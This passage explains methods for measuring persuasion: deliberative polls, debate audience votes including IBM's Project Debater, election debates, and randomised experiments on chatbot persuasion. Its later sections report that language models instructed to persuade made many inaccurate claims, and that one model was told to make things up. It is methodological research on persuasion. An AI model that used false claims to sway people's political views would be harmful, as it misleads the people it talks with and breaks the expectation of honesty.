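*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, describes an experiment in Connecticut in March 2002 that avoided much of this problem by having everyone attend the same weekend and varying only the order of the discussions. The researchers interviewed 1,032 people in and around New Haven, and 133 attended. The participants discussed two local issues: whether the airport should expand its passenger service, and whether towns should share the property tax they collect from new businesses. The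 researchers divided the participants at random into sixteen groups. Eight groups, also chosen at random, discussed the airport on Saturday morning and tax sharing in the afternoon, and the other eight did the reverse.

Everyone answered the questions in the first interview, at midday on Saturday and at the end of the weekend. The midday answers matter most. By then all the participants had accepted the invitation, received briefing papers on both issues, talked to friends and family, met their groups over dinner and spent a morning in moderated discussion. They differed only in what they had discussed. Each half of the sample therefore served as an active control for the other:

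effect of discussing tax sharing = average opinion on tax sharing in the groups that had discussed it − average opinion in the groups that had discussed the airport

The answers at the end of the weekend are less useful for this purpose, because by then each half had discussed both issues and a Sunday session had covered the two together.

J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary from a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports that people who had discussed tax sharing changed their opinions on it dramatically, while those who had not yet discussed it did not change theirs at all. The invitation, the briefing papers and the conversations beforehand apparently had no effect by themselves. Over the weekend as a whole, opinion moved towards voluntary or state-encouraged sharing, and away from both compulsory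 sharing and letting each town keep all its own revenue.

Opinion moved away from airport expansion, but the morning's discussion explained much less of this change than it did for tax sharing. Farrar and colleagues suggest that discussion changes opinions more when an issue is unfamiliar. In the year before the event, the main local newspaper had published 74 articles on the airport and mentioned tax sharing seven times, so most participants had probably already heard the arguments about the airport. This explanation is plausible, and J-PAL notes that other deliberative polls show larger changes on less prominent issues. However, the two issues also differed in ways other than press coverage, so this comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

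The New Haven design would suit a test of chatbots. Half the participants could discuss one policy with the model while the other half discussed a different one, and each half would be the control group for the other's issue. But this design, like a control chat about travel, would leave some of the demand effect in place.

The experiment also bears on the complaint that organisers can steer a deliberative poll through the briefing. Someone has to decide which proposals to include and which arguments are strongest, and a committee can approve a text that gives both sides equal space but not equally good arguments. In Dallas, opinion on immigration shifted strongly in favour of immigrants and refugees. Fishkin and colleagues reply that they made every effort at balance, and note that many participants spoke about relatives or acquaintances who were undocumented. According to the 2024 article,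 opinion moved to the right on the economy, by about half a point on the 0 to 10 scale, and to the left on the other four topics. This counts against a uniform political slant, but a briefing could still be lopsided on one topic.

The New Haven poll shows that reading a briefing may not change opinions until people discuss it. The briefing's content could still influence them, because moderators build the discussion around its arguments. To measure that influence, organisers would have to randomly assign different versions of the briefing to different groups.

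### Persuasion by the other people at the table

Random assignment to small groups allows another comparison, even at an event with no control group. On 26 June 2010 the organisation AmericaSpeaks brought nearly 3,000 people together in nineteen American cities to discuss the federal budget deficit. Within each city it seated them at random, typically ten to a table, so some tables happened to have more conservatives and others more liberals. If the people at a table persuade one another, a participant's later opinions should depend on who else was at her table.

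The researchers who surveyed the event before and after used this fact to separate persuasion from answer error. They asked about six ways to reduce the deficit, such as taxing the rich or cutting defence, and treated each answer as the sum of three parts:

answer = general left–right position + view on this particular policy + error

When someone moves from "agree" to "neither", any of the three may have changed. Which one cannot be identified from that person's two answers alone, but the views of the others at the table can help. A slip of the pen is unrelated to the politics of the strangers sitting nearby, so if changes in answers follow those strangers' starting views, error cannot explain the pattern.

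Suppose moderates at tables with an average position of 40 on a left–right scale finish at 48, while those at tables averaging 60 finish at 52. Errors raise some individual answers and lower others at both kinds of table, but they should not shift the two groups in opposite directions. The four-point difference is therefore an effect of the people the moderates sat with, equal to 0.2 points for each point of difference between the table averages.

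The full statistical model estimates how far a person's general left–right position moves with the average starting position of their tablemates. Moderates moved substantially towards the politics of their table. The same model also estimates whether people at the same table changed together on a particular policy, beyond any general move to the left or right. They did, and liberals, moderates and conservatives did so to the same degree. The researchers found the same patterns in data from a 2007 event on health care in California.

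This method measures a narrower effect than the Dallas comparison. Every table had the same reading material and videos, so the method excludes any effect these had on everyone and measures only the difference that the table made. Some of that difference may not be persuasion by fellow participants. Each table had its own moderator, and one who unintentionally favoured some argument would also make the people there change together. The link between tablemates' starting positions and a person's general shift is safer evidence, because the moderator's views did not affect who sat where.

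If people at a table change together, a deliberative poll also contains less information than its number of participants suggests. With groups of m people and a correlation ρ between the changes of people in the same group, the variance of an average is larger than it would be for independent individuals by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With groups of eight and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.7, so New Haven's 133 participants would give about as much information as 78 people who had never met. An analysis that ignores the groups will make its estimates look more precise than they are.

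### Group pressure

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion tends to push a group further in the direction it already leans, because members hear mostly arguments for the side they started on and adjust their views to match those around them. Organizers of deliberative polls try to prevent this with balanced briefing papers, mixed groups and confidential answers. Confidentiality relieves one form of pressure, since participants don't have to defend their final answers to the group, but it helps less if they have already come to share the group's view.

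Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked for the results of group pressure in 21 deliberative polls. Their unit was one small group's opinions on one issue, which gave them 2,601 cases. For each case they calculated three changes:

- homogenisation, the fall in the standard deviation of opinions within the group;
- polarisation, the movement of the group's average towards the end of the scale it was already nearer;
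- domination, the movement of the average towards the starting views of the men, the better educated or the better off.

They found that none of these was routine or strong. Opinions within groups became very slightly more alike. Average opinions moved slightly towards the middle instead of the extremes, and slightly away from the views of the advantaged members.

This is good evidence against a general law that discussion makes groups more extreme. It does not rule out pressure in particular groups, because one group may give in to its loudest member while another reacts against its own, and the two shifts can cancel out. It also cannot show that people ended up with better opinions. Luskin and colleagues define the ideal attitude as the one a person would hold with unlimited information and reflection, and they acknowledge that nobody can observe it.

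### Mixing, spread and moderation

Averages and standard deviations don't show how individuals moved relative to one another. Suppose three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8 before a discussion, and the ratings afterwards are 4, 5 and 6. The person who answered 2 may have moved to 4 and the person who answered 8 to 6, while the third stayed at 5. Or the person who answered 2 may have moved to 6 and become the strongest supporter, while the others dropped from 5 to 4 and from 8 to 5. The average and standard deviation are the same in both cases.

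Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, call this reshuffling "opinion mixing" and measure it with Kendall's rank correlation, τ. To calculate it, the researcher takes every pair of people and checks whether they are in the same order before and after:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) ÷ all pairs

If everyone keeps the same order, τ is 1, and a lower τ means more mixing. In the second case above, two of the three pairs reverse, so τ is −1/3.

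They applied the measure to two large online deliberative polls that Stanford ran with the technology company Meta. The 2022 event, on safety in virtual worlds, had 6,342 participants in 32 countries and a control group of 6,101. The 2023 event, on generative AI, had 1,529 participants and 1,094 controls. People were randomly assigned to the discussion or the control group, and an automated moderator managed speaking turns. In 2022 the median τ across 71 questions was 0.248 after deliberation and 0.296 in the control group, and τ was lower after deliberation on 69 of them. In 2023 the medians were 0.327 and 0.385.

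The difference is consistent but small compared with the change in the control group. A τ of 0.296 means that about 35 per cent of pairs changed order in that group, whose members only answered the questions twice. Among people who deliberated, about 38 per cent of pairs changed order. Most of the reordering therefore came from unstable answers or from changes that would have happened without deliberation.

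The second measure is dispersion, the change in the variance of opinions. Answering the questions again made opinions more alike even without deliberation. In 2022 the control group's variance fell on 69 of 71 questions. After discussion, the deliberators' opinions converged on 43 questions and diverged on 28. Repeated questioning could therefore explain some of the slight homogenisation that Luskin and colleagues found, without any group pressure.

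The third is the moderation of extremes, which Goyal and colleagues measure as the correlation between a person's first answer and her later change, with the sign reversed. A positive score means that high answers tended to fall and low ones to rise. Regression to the mean guarantees a positive score in almost any survey. If the spread of answers stays the same and the two sets of answers have a correlation of r, the score equals

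√((1 − r) ÷ 2).

Even two sets of random answers would score 0.71. In 2022 the median score was 0.591 after deliberation and 0.582 in the control group. In 2023 the medians were 0.564 and 0.526. Deliberation softened extreme views a little more than answering twice did. This measure also overlaps with mixing, because anything that reshuffles opinions lowers r, and a lower r raises the score in the formula.

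Goyal and colleagues studied which kinds of argument were associated with opinion change at a third event, Shaping Our Future, which involved 617 participants from 38 American colleges and universities in 2021. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to code 6,232 statements from the transcripts for how far each supported the proposal under discussion, whether it offered examples or anecdotes, and whether it introduced something new. Four graduate students also coded the level of support in 40 of the statements. All four agreed on only 37.5 per cent of them, but the model's ratings were generally as close to the consensus as an individual student's.

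Opinion shifted more toward a proposal in rooms where the discussion was more supportive of it. Each additional point of average support, on a scale from 0 to 2, was associated with a further shift of 1.6 points on the 0 to 10 opinion scale. This relation was stronger where speakers gave more examples and anecdotes, but new ideas made no detectable difference. Among participants who said nothing about a proposal, the shift was 1.2 points for each point of support, so the pattern is not only due to speakers persuading themselves.

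Goyal and colleagues state that these are associations. The event had no control group, and some people may have spoken in favour because the briefing had already changed their minds. The study's measure of justification is also narrow, since an anecdote can be vivid without being a good reason. To learn whether examples persuade, researchers would need to control which arguments each room hears. That is difficult with human participants, who choose what to say, but much easier with a chatbot, which researchers can instruct to use examples in some conversations and not in others.

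## What debate audience votes can and cannot show

An Oxford-style debate fits the exchange of arguments into one evening and, unlike a deliberative poll, names a winner. Audience members vote for the motion, against it or undecided before the first speech, and vote again after the last. If F1 and A1 are the percentages for and against in the first vote, and F2 and A2 the percentages in the second, the side arguing for the motion wins when

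F2 − F1 > A2 − A1.

O'Connell's *Winning a Debate* gives an example in which support for a motion rises from 40 to 45 per cent and opposition from 35 to 43. The opposing side wins because it gained eight points and the supporting side gained five. It would have lost if only the final vote counted, because more of the audience still supports the motion than opposes it.

### Who moved

Suppose an audience of 100 people starts with 40 for the motion, 40 against and 20 undecided, and finishes with 50 for, 45 against and 5 undecided. The side for the motion wins because it gained ten votes and the other side gained five. At least 15 people must have changed position, because the undecided group shrank by 15, but everyone could have. The totals would be the same if all 40 supporters became opponents, 35 opponents became supporters, the other 5 opponents became undecided, and the undecided voters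 split 15 for and 5 against.

To find out what happened, organisers have to link each person's second ballot to the first. They can then fill in a table of transitions, such as this invented one, in which every figure is a percentage of the whole audience:

| Before ↓ / After → | For | Against | Undecided | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | 33 | 6 | 1 | 40 |
| Against | 8 | 31 | 1 | 40 |
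| Undecided | 9 | 8 | 3 | 20 |
| Total after | 50 | 45 | 5 | 100 |

The diagonal contains the 67 per cent of this audience who voted the same way twice. The other third changed their votes. The side for the motion gained 17 points and lost 7, for a net gain of 10. Of those 10 points, 8 came from people who had been undecided. Only 2 came from opponents, because 8 per cent of the audience switched from against to for, while 6 per cent switched from for to against.

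Vote totals can hide how many people changed their vote, as they did in a 2015 debate about whether courts or colleges should decide sexual-assault cases. According to a news report quoted in the blog post *What's wrong with this picture* (2015), 56 per cent of the audience favoured the courts both before and after. Support for the colleges more than doubled from 12 per cent, and the undecided share fell from about a third to 14 per cent. Nearly half the audience had changed their vote, although the totals suggest that only about 18 per cent had, all of them previously undecided. Some people must have left the courts' side and been replaced by others, though the blogger assumed that everyone who changed came from outside the 56 per cent.

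### What Intelligence Squared's records show

The American offshoot of Intelligence Squared, now called Open to Debate, has the best-known collection of such votes. Drutman (2016), in *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US*, analysed the 119 debates it had held since 2006. He left out undecided voters and calculated the motion's share of the remaining votes before and after each debate. On average, this share shifted 10.3 percentage points towards the winner. The median shift was 15.3 points in debates on science and technology and 7.6 in those on politics. The largest shift in a single debate was 46 points, on the motion "Men Are Finished".

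The average shift of 10.3 points towards the winner describes how much results vary from one debate to another, not the persuasive effect of a good debater. The winner is, by definition, the side that gained more, so the average shift towards winners will be positive even if neither side is better on the whole. If shifts towards the motion were scattered around zero in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 13 points, the average shift towards the winner would be about 10 points. Random voting can't explain all of the variation. In an audience of 400, if a third of the voters switched sides by the toss of a coin, the average net shift would be about 2 points. The rest must come from differences between debates, such as the quality of the speakers, the wording of the motion or how much the audience already knew.

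Drutman suggests that audiences move more on science because they know less about it and have fewer party cues. He did not test this explanation, but it fits the larger changes on unfamiliar issues in deliberative polls.

From 2012, Intelligence Squared also recorded how each audience member voted before and after a debate. O'Connell collected these records for 88 debates and compared the official results with those under a stricter rule, by which a side wins only if it converts a larger proportion of its opponents than the other side does and also attracts a larger proportion of the undecided. The two methods produced opposite winners in six debates.

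One of the six, in June 2018, was on the motion "Trigger Warning: Safe Spaces Are Dangerous". Before the debate, 57 per cent of the audience supported the motion and 25 per cent opposed it. The side for the motion won over 44 per cent of its initial opponents and lost 26 per cent of its initial supporters to the other side. It also won 39 per cent of the undecided, against 33 per cent for the other side. But because it started with more supporters than opponents, it gained about 11 per cent of the audience from the other side and lost about 15 per cent to it. Support for the motion fell by one percentage point, opposition rose by ten, and the opponents won.

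### The advantage of starting behind

The same arithmetic applies to any lopsided audience. Suppose a share f of the audience begins in favour and a share a against, and each side converts the same proportion c of the other's supporters. Leaving aside the undecided, support for the motion changes by

c × (a − f).

If 70 per cent of the audience starts in favour (f), 30 per cent starts against (a) and a tenth of each side switches (c), support falls by 4 points even though the speakers were equally persuasive. To break even, the popular side would have to convert opponents at f/a times the rate at which it loses supporters, or about 2.3 times in this example. Random ballot errors also push the totals towards equality, much as regression to the mean does with ratings.

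The economist Robin Hanson suggested that debate audiences might drift towards an even split, and collected results from Intelligence Squared to check. Readers of his blog, Overcoming Bias, discussed charts of 27 debates in which initially unpopular positions tended to gain. The economist Alex Tabarrok found the same pattern in *Debating Economics* (Marginal Revolution, 2009). He reasoned that if debates were evenly matched on average, an audience that started at 30 to 70 should also end at 30 to 70 on average, because new information should not move people in a direction they could have predicted.

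If a speaker defends a position with no initial supporters, support for it cannot fall, but the opponent can still win by gaining more of the undecided audience members. Bryan Caplan, another economist, slightly overstated the advantage when he wrote on Econlib (2020) that such a speaker "cannot lose".

The later records are less clear about how much a side's initial support matters. Drutman found that unpopular positions tended to gain support, especially on science and technology, but on politics and economics popular positions were about as likely to gain as unpopular ones. In O'Connell's data, the side for the motion won only one of the seven debates in which it began with at least 60 per cent support. Its change in support was significantly worse in the 11 debates it began with 55 per cent or more than in the rest (p = 0.004), but he chose the 55 per cent cutoff after looking at the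 data, and 11 debates is a small sample. He saw no similar trend when the opposing side began far ahead. In most debates, each side began with between 20 and 50 per cent support, and he found no obvious bias in these.

O'Connell's stricter method has the opposite fault of favouring the side that starts ahead. Sides that began with at least half the audience nearly always won, because a few converts make up a large share of a small opposition. An evaluator comparing two persuaders should publish the whole transition table, because picking a single winner from it requires choosing how much to favour the side that starts behind.

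### Voters who say they are undecided

Tabarrok also distrusted the undecided votes, whose share fell in every debate he looked at, often by a lot. In one debate, about 30 per cent of the audience said they were undecided on whether it is wrong to pay for sex. He doubted that so many people had arrived without a view, and doubted even more that most of them formed one that night, so he concluded that many were lying.

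The scoring rule rewards supporters who hide their opinion in the first vote. A supporter who votes "undecided" first and "for" afterwards adds to her side's gain, while one who votes "for" both times adds nothing. Voters may also have more innocent reasons for starting as "undecided". One reader of Hanson's blog suggested that people may think it polite to claim an open mind before hearing the arguments. Others may lean one way, but not strongly enough to vote for it until they have heard the debate. In each case, the second vote reveals an opinion that the debate did not create.

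Undecided voters can also produce an apparent underdog effect without anyone lying. Tabarrok's chart, like Drutman's calculation, used only decided votes. If an audience starts 60 for, 20 against and 20 undecided, and the undecided split evenly, the result is 70 to 30. Both sides gain ten points, so the debate is a tie under the official rule. But the minority's share of decided votes rises from 25 to 30 per cent. This explains some of the pattern in Tabarrok's chart, though not cases where the popular side lost votes outright.

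Asking for a rating from 0 to 100 instead of a vote would help, because someone who leans towards the motion could say so at the start. It would not stop a determined partisan from giving a false first answer.

Even honest voters may interpret the motion differently in the second vote. Caplan suggested this on Econlib (2013) after losing a debate on the motion "Let Anyone Take a Job Anywhere". He argued that many people first voted for it because they were pro-immigration by American standards, meaning that they supported an amnesty or more visas for skilled workers. In his account, the debate then made them take the motion literally, and they voted against it without changing their views on immigration. Caplan admits that the theory is self-serving, and his only striking evidence was that it fitted one of the speakers on his own side. But the problem he describes is real, and organisers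 could reduce it by asking about specific policies as well as the motion.

### Who is in the room, and who stays

People choose to attend a debate, often because they care about the subject or admire a speaker. Drutman calls the Intelligence Squared audience small, nonrepresentative and self-selected. Results from such an audience may not apply to people who would not attend. Self-selection can also favour one side, since an audience drawn by a libertarian organisation may contain committed libertarians and only lukewarm opponents.

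Some audience members leave before the second vote or don't bother to cast it. Suppose 200 people support a motion and 200 oppose it. Nobody changes their mind, but 60 opponents go home early. The second vote is 200 to 140, and support appears to have risen from 50 to 59 per cent. *The Mythical Swing Voter* (Gelman, Goel and colleagues, 2016) found a similar problem in polls from the 2012 American presidential campaign. Most surveys showed large swings around the first televised debate, but much of the apparent movement came from changes in who answered the polls. Counting only people who voted both times prevents this error, but the result describes only those people, and the others might have reacted differently.

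A debate audience also has no control group. Some people would have changed their vote even without hearing the debate, and in a transition table they look the same as people who were persuaded. Organisers could fix this by holding two debates at once, assigning ticket-holders at random to one or the other, and asking everyone to vote on both motions before and after. Each audience would then be the control group for the other's motion, as in the New Haven deliberative poll.

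That design would estimate the effect of the whole debate, which is the effect of one side's case minus the other's. The effect would be zero if two persuasive speakers cancelled each other out, and also if neither speaker persuaded anyone. To measure one speaker's contribution, organisers would have to vary that speaker and keep the opponent and motion the same.

### Project Debater against Harish Natarajan

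On 11 February 2019, IBM used this kind of vote to test an AI system in public. Project Debater, which the company had been developing since 2012, argued that governments should subsidise preschools. Its opponent was Harish Natarajan, a grand finalist at the 2016 World Debating Championships. Each side had 15 minutes to prepare, then gave a four-minute opening speech, a four-minute rebuttal and a two-minute summary.

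The system predated today's chatbots and worked differently. It searched hundreds of millions of articles for claims and evidence supporting its side of the motion, and combined them with general arguments that experts had written in advance. To rebut an opponent, it predicted what they might say and checked the opponent's speech for those points. It spoke in a synthetic female voice.

The Jakarta Post's *IBM says AI debate loss is still a win* (2019), an Agence France-Presse report based on IBM's own account, gives the percentages for and against in both votes. The undecided figures below are what is left of 100% in each vote.

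| Position on preschool subsidies | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| For (Project Debater's side) | 79% | 62% | −17 |
| Against (Natarajan's side) | 13% | 30% | +17 |
| Undecided | 8% | 8% | 0 |

Natarajan won clearly, and IBM conceded. But VentureBeat's *IBM's AI takes on world-class debater in argument about preschool* (2019) described the contest as an apparent draw, in which 17 per cent of the audience on each side had changed their minds. This counts one shift twice, because support fell by 17 points and opposition rose by 17, as would happen if 17 per cent of the audience moved from Project Debater's side to Natarajan's.

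The totals are compatible with anything from 17 to 59 per cent of the audience changing position. At the upper limit, everyone who began against or undecided would have joined Project Debater's side, while a larger number of its original supporters would have left it.

Government Technology's *Human bests IBM's Project Debater AI in public showdown* reported that 416 of about 700 spectators voted both before and after the debate. With that many voters, a swing of 17 points is far too large to be chance. But more than a third of the spectators did not vote both times, and those who did were an unusual group. The audience at IBM's own conference consisted of journalists, technology insiders and software engineers, according to *IBM's AI 'Miss Debater' Was Strong on Facts, Short on Emotion* (Carville and Kahn, 2019). They might have been harder to impress than the general public, or more eager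 to see the AI succeed.

The starting votes also put Project Debater at a severe disadvantage. Leaving aside the undecided, it had to convert Natarajan's supporters at six times the rate at which he converted its own to break even. If each speaker had converted 26 per cent of the other's supporters, Natarajan would have gained about 20 points and lost about 3, giving the same swing of 17. The published result therefore cannot show which speaker was more persuasive. The transition table might have shown this, although only about 54 of the 416 voters (13 per cent) initially supported Natarajan.

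By Drutman's method, the swing among decided voters was 18.5 points. That is above the average for Intelligence Squared debates but far below the largest swings, all of which came from debates between humans. Any two capable speakers might occasionally produce a swing this large with such a lopsided audience.

One debate also cannot separate the speaker's effect on the vote from the motion's. The case against preschool subsidies may have been newer to this audience than the case for them, in which case a human champion arguing for the subsidies might have lost as many votes as the machine did. To find out, IBM would have needed to hold debates before other audiences, with a human in Project Debater's place and the sides sometimes reversed. All 416 voters heard the same two performances, so a larger audience would have made the estimate of that evening's swing more precise, but would not have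 shown how the system would perform on another evening.

The organisers also asked which side had better enriched the audience's knowledge of the subject. Synced (2019) reported that almost 60 per cent chose Project Debater and 20 per cent chose Natarajan. Government Technology reported the opposite, but VentureBeat and Carville and Kahn agree with Synced. So does Noam Slonim, who led the project and told Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too* that the system scored significantly higher than humans on this question in almost all its debates. The audience could find the machine more informative and still move towards its opponent. Approval of a speaker, like ratings of how convincing a message seems, is therefore a poor substitute for measuring opinions.

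Slonim considers the audience vote a reasonable measure, but his slides, *Project Debater*, list its limits. A lopsided first vote puts the leading side at a disadvantage, voting depends on factors that are hard to control, and a large impartial audience is hard to assemble even once. The team held other live debates, including one on telemedicine in which the system changed nine people's positions, but could not stage enough of them to track progress.

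IBM therefore turned to paid raters, who read speeches on about 80 motions. Groups of 20 rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the first speaker was giving a decent performance. Project Debater averaged above 3 on 96 per cent of the motions and at least 4 on 64 per cent. This method allowed IBM to test many topics cheaply and compare the system's opening speeches with those of other programs and of human experts. But the raters judged the quality of the speeches, not whether their own opinions had changed, and they read the speeches instead of hearing them in a live debate. IBM had to choose between testing many topics and measuring opinion change. Later experiments with large language models could do both, because a chatbot can hold thousands of separate conversations on many topics, with each participant's opinion rated before and after.

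### Televised election debates

Researchers cannot keep a national television debate from a random half of voters, and even people who don't watch it hear about it from friends and the news. *How Do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?* (Le Pennec and Pons, 2019) uses the dates on which survey interviewers happened to reach people as a substitute for a control group.

The study combined surveys from 62 elections in ten countries between 1952 and 2017. The surveys asked people before the election how they intended to vote, and asked the same people afterwards how they had voted. Most assigned the date of the first interview at random. If a debate takes place 20 days before an election, people interviewed 21 days before the election and those interviewed 19 days before should therefore be alike on average, except that only the second group has had the chance to see the debate. If the debate helps people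 settle on a candidate, the second group's stated intentions should match their eventual votes more often, because in the first group any change of mind the debate causes comes after the interview and shows up as a mismatch.

The second group was also interviewed two days closer to the election, and voters settle on a choice as election day approaches. Sixty days before an election, 71 per cent of voters named the choice they later reported, and by the day before it 88 per cent did, an average rise of about a quarter of a point a day. Le Pennec and Pons could separate this trend from the effect of a debate because different elections held debates at different times. An election with no debate 20 days before the vote shows how much this share normally rises around then. The method relies on organisers not having scheduled debates for times when voters were about to make up their minds anyway.

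For this part of their study, Le Pennec and Pons used 56 debates in 31 elections and seven countries. About 65 per cent of respondents said they had watched. On average, the debates had no detectable effect on how often people's voting intentions matched their eventual votes, and the estimate ruled out an increase of more than half a percentage point. A typical debate therefore accounted for at most 3 per cent of the rise in consistency over the last two months of a campaign. Le Pennec and Pons also found no effect among people who said they had watched, for first debates, or in close races.

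The consistency measure can detect changes that the totals from a debate hall miss. If a debate wins some voters for one candidate and an equal number for the other, the vote shares stay the same, but consistency rises because both groups have reached their final choice. The measure can still miss changes if a debate moves some people towards their eventual vote and others temporarily away from it, because the two effects can cancel out.

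The swings at Intelligence Squared may still be real, because its debates differ from election debates in many ways. Viewers of an election debate have usually heard about the candidates for months, and many are loyal to a party. Le Pennec and Pons note that experiments in poorer democracies, where voters have less information about parliamentary candidates, have found substantial effects from debates.

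The timing of the measurement matters too. Le Pennec and Pons cite a laboratory experiment in which 145 people watched the final American presidential debate of 2004, and their ratings of the candidates changed a lot immediately afterwards. In their own data, Le Pennec and Pons found no effect on vote intentions one to three days after a debate, which they take as a sign that the effects fade quickly. Debate halls take their second vote within minutes of the closing speeches, when the arguments are freshest. An easy check, proposed by a reader of Overcoming Bias, is to ask the audience again a week or a month later.

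## The standard chatbot persuasion experiment

Most experiments on chatbot persuasion now follow much the same procedure. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used it on an unusually large scale, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Its three experiments ran between December 2024 and May 2025, with participants recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

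### One session, step by step

Participants first take a short writing test, which screens out people who won't type full sentences. Such people are likely to abandon a chat, and if they did so after random assignment, one group might lose more of them than another, making the groups less alike. Those who pass read a consent form, which mentions that they may talk to an AI model. The software then picks an issue for each participant at random, so that they can't choose one they have already made up their minds about.

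For the first conversations, the researchers took ten policy positions from YouGov polls. They chose a balance of left-wing and right-wing positions with moderate support, which left room for opinions to change. They later added 697 more. With so many issues, one unusually weak motion cannot decide the result, which might have happened with Project Debater.

The participant answers three questions, each on a scale from 0 to 100, about how much she agrees with the position, and explains her view in her own words. Using three questions reduces random error, though asking them before the conversation may shrink the measured effect.

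The software then assigns her at random to a persuasive conversation or to the control group. The control is usually active, meaning that participants in that group also chat with a machine, but about an irrelevant subject. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), for example, control participants discussed subjects such as recycling or antibiotics in the same chat window as everyone else.

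The conversation lasts between two and ten turns, where a turn is one message from the participant and one reply. The minimum ensures that everyone who finishes has seen at least some of the chatbot's argument, and the maximum stops a few enthusiasts from seeing far more of it than the rest. Participants could collect their full fee after two turns, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes. Because they decided when to stop, people who were coming round to the chatbot's view may have kept talking for longer, so a link between longer conversations and more changed minds would not show that length persuades.

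Immediately afterwards, the participant answers the same three questions again, rates the conversation and reads a debrief. The debrief explains the study's purpose, which matters when a chatbot was instructed to persuade and may have said false things. It has to come after the second set of answers, because an earlier explanation would become part of the treatment.

Between 1.7 and 3.5 per cent of participants dropped out after assignment without giving a second rating, and the rate differed somewhat between conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues' main results stayed the same when they filled in each missing answer with the person's first rating, which assumes that nobody who left had changed their mind.

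### What made the chatbots persuasive

The average persuasive conversation moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points relative to the control group. The differences between conditions are more informative, because the researchers assigned the conditions at random too.

Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. A message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 2.9 points further. For the larger GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and the conversation by another 3.6. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had earlier found, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The later experiments were much larger and could detect a three-point difference more easily. They do not show that interaction caused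 the extra persuasion, though, because a seven-turn conversation normally contains far more than 200 words of argument. Researchers could separate the effect of interaction from that of additional argument by showing the reading group transcripts of other people's conversations.

The amount of factual material in a conversation seems to matter a great deal. The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to listen at length before arguing. Telling the models to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values and prolonged listening did worse than that simple instruction. Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more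 persuasion. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but with only eight instructions, its 95 per cent interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99.

When models made more claims, the claims were also less accurate. Overall, 81 per cent of their claims were accurate, according to an automated check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims. Telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, but the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points, so this was a weak test of whether falsehoods persuade.

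Tailoring the argument to the participant's background and stated reasons added about 0.4 points. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6. Later adjustments to a trained model could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least twelve candidate replies would be most persuasive, and sent the participant that reply. This raised a small, freely available Llama model from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

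An evaluator who tests a model only as its developer ships it may underestimate how persuasive a determined user could make it. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instruction, training and tailoring at 15.9 points, and at 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. In those conversations, 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate.

### Voters in three elections

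In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) applied the procedure to candidates rather than policies. Their chatbots argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 US election, and for either of the two leading candidates in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the conversations moved people in all three countries towards the candidate they had liked less.

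Participants also said how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table compares people who heard the case for a candidate with people who heard the case for the opponent.

| Election | Candidate | Difference in share intending to vote for the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris | 3.1 points |
| United States | Trump | 2.2 points |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 points |
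| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 points |
| Poland, first round | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 points |
| Poland, first round | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 points |

Each of these differences combines two persuasive effects, because nobody in the comparison had a neutral conversation. Among Americans who heard the case for Harris, the share intending to vote for her rose by 2.1 points. The rest of the 3.1-point difference came from the other group, where the chatbot argued for Trump. The measured effect of the same chatbot would have been smaller if the control group had chatted about something irrelevant. The effects in Canada and Poland were still clearly larger than in the United States. Americans may have had more settled opinions of Trump and Harris, but the reason is uncertain because the chatbots' instructions also differed between the experiments.

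The Canadian turnout results show how raw changes can mislead. More than half of Carney's supporters initially rated their likelihood of voting at 100 per cent. After talking to the pro-Carney chatbot, those who began lower rose by 5.4 points, while those who began at 100 fell by 1.2. Regression to the mean would produce both changes without any persuasion. When Lin and colleagues compared Carney's supporters across the randomly assigned chatbots, the difference was 0.45 points, which chance could easily explain.

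Some of the Canadian and Polish chatbots had instructions to avoid facts and evidence. Poilievre's share of intended votes rose by 7.2 points after ordinary persuasive conversations, but by only 2.5 after conversations without facts. For the other three candidates in those countries, the instructions had no significant effect on vote choice. So the voting results agree with the idea that facts persuade, but less consistently than the policy experiments do. Forbidding facts may also make a model worse at conversation generally, which would make facts seem more important than they are.

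### Against skilled humans

These effects don't show whether a person could have done as well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had human persuaders use the same chat window. Participants rated one of ten UK policies, talked to a human or an AI without being told which, and rated the policy again. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral subject. The AI persuaders were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to supply information.

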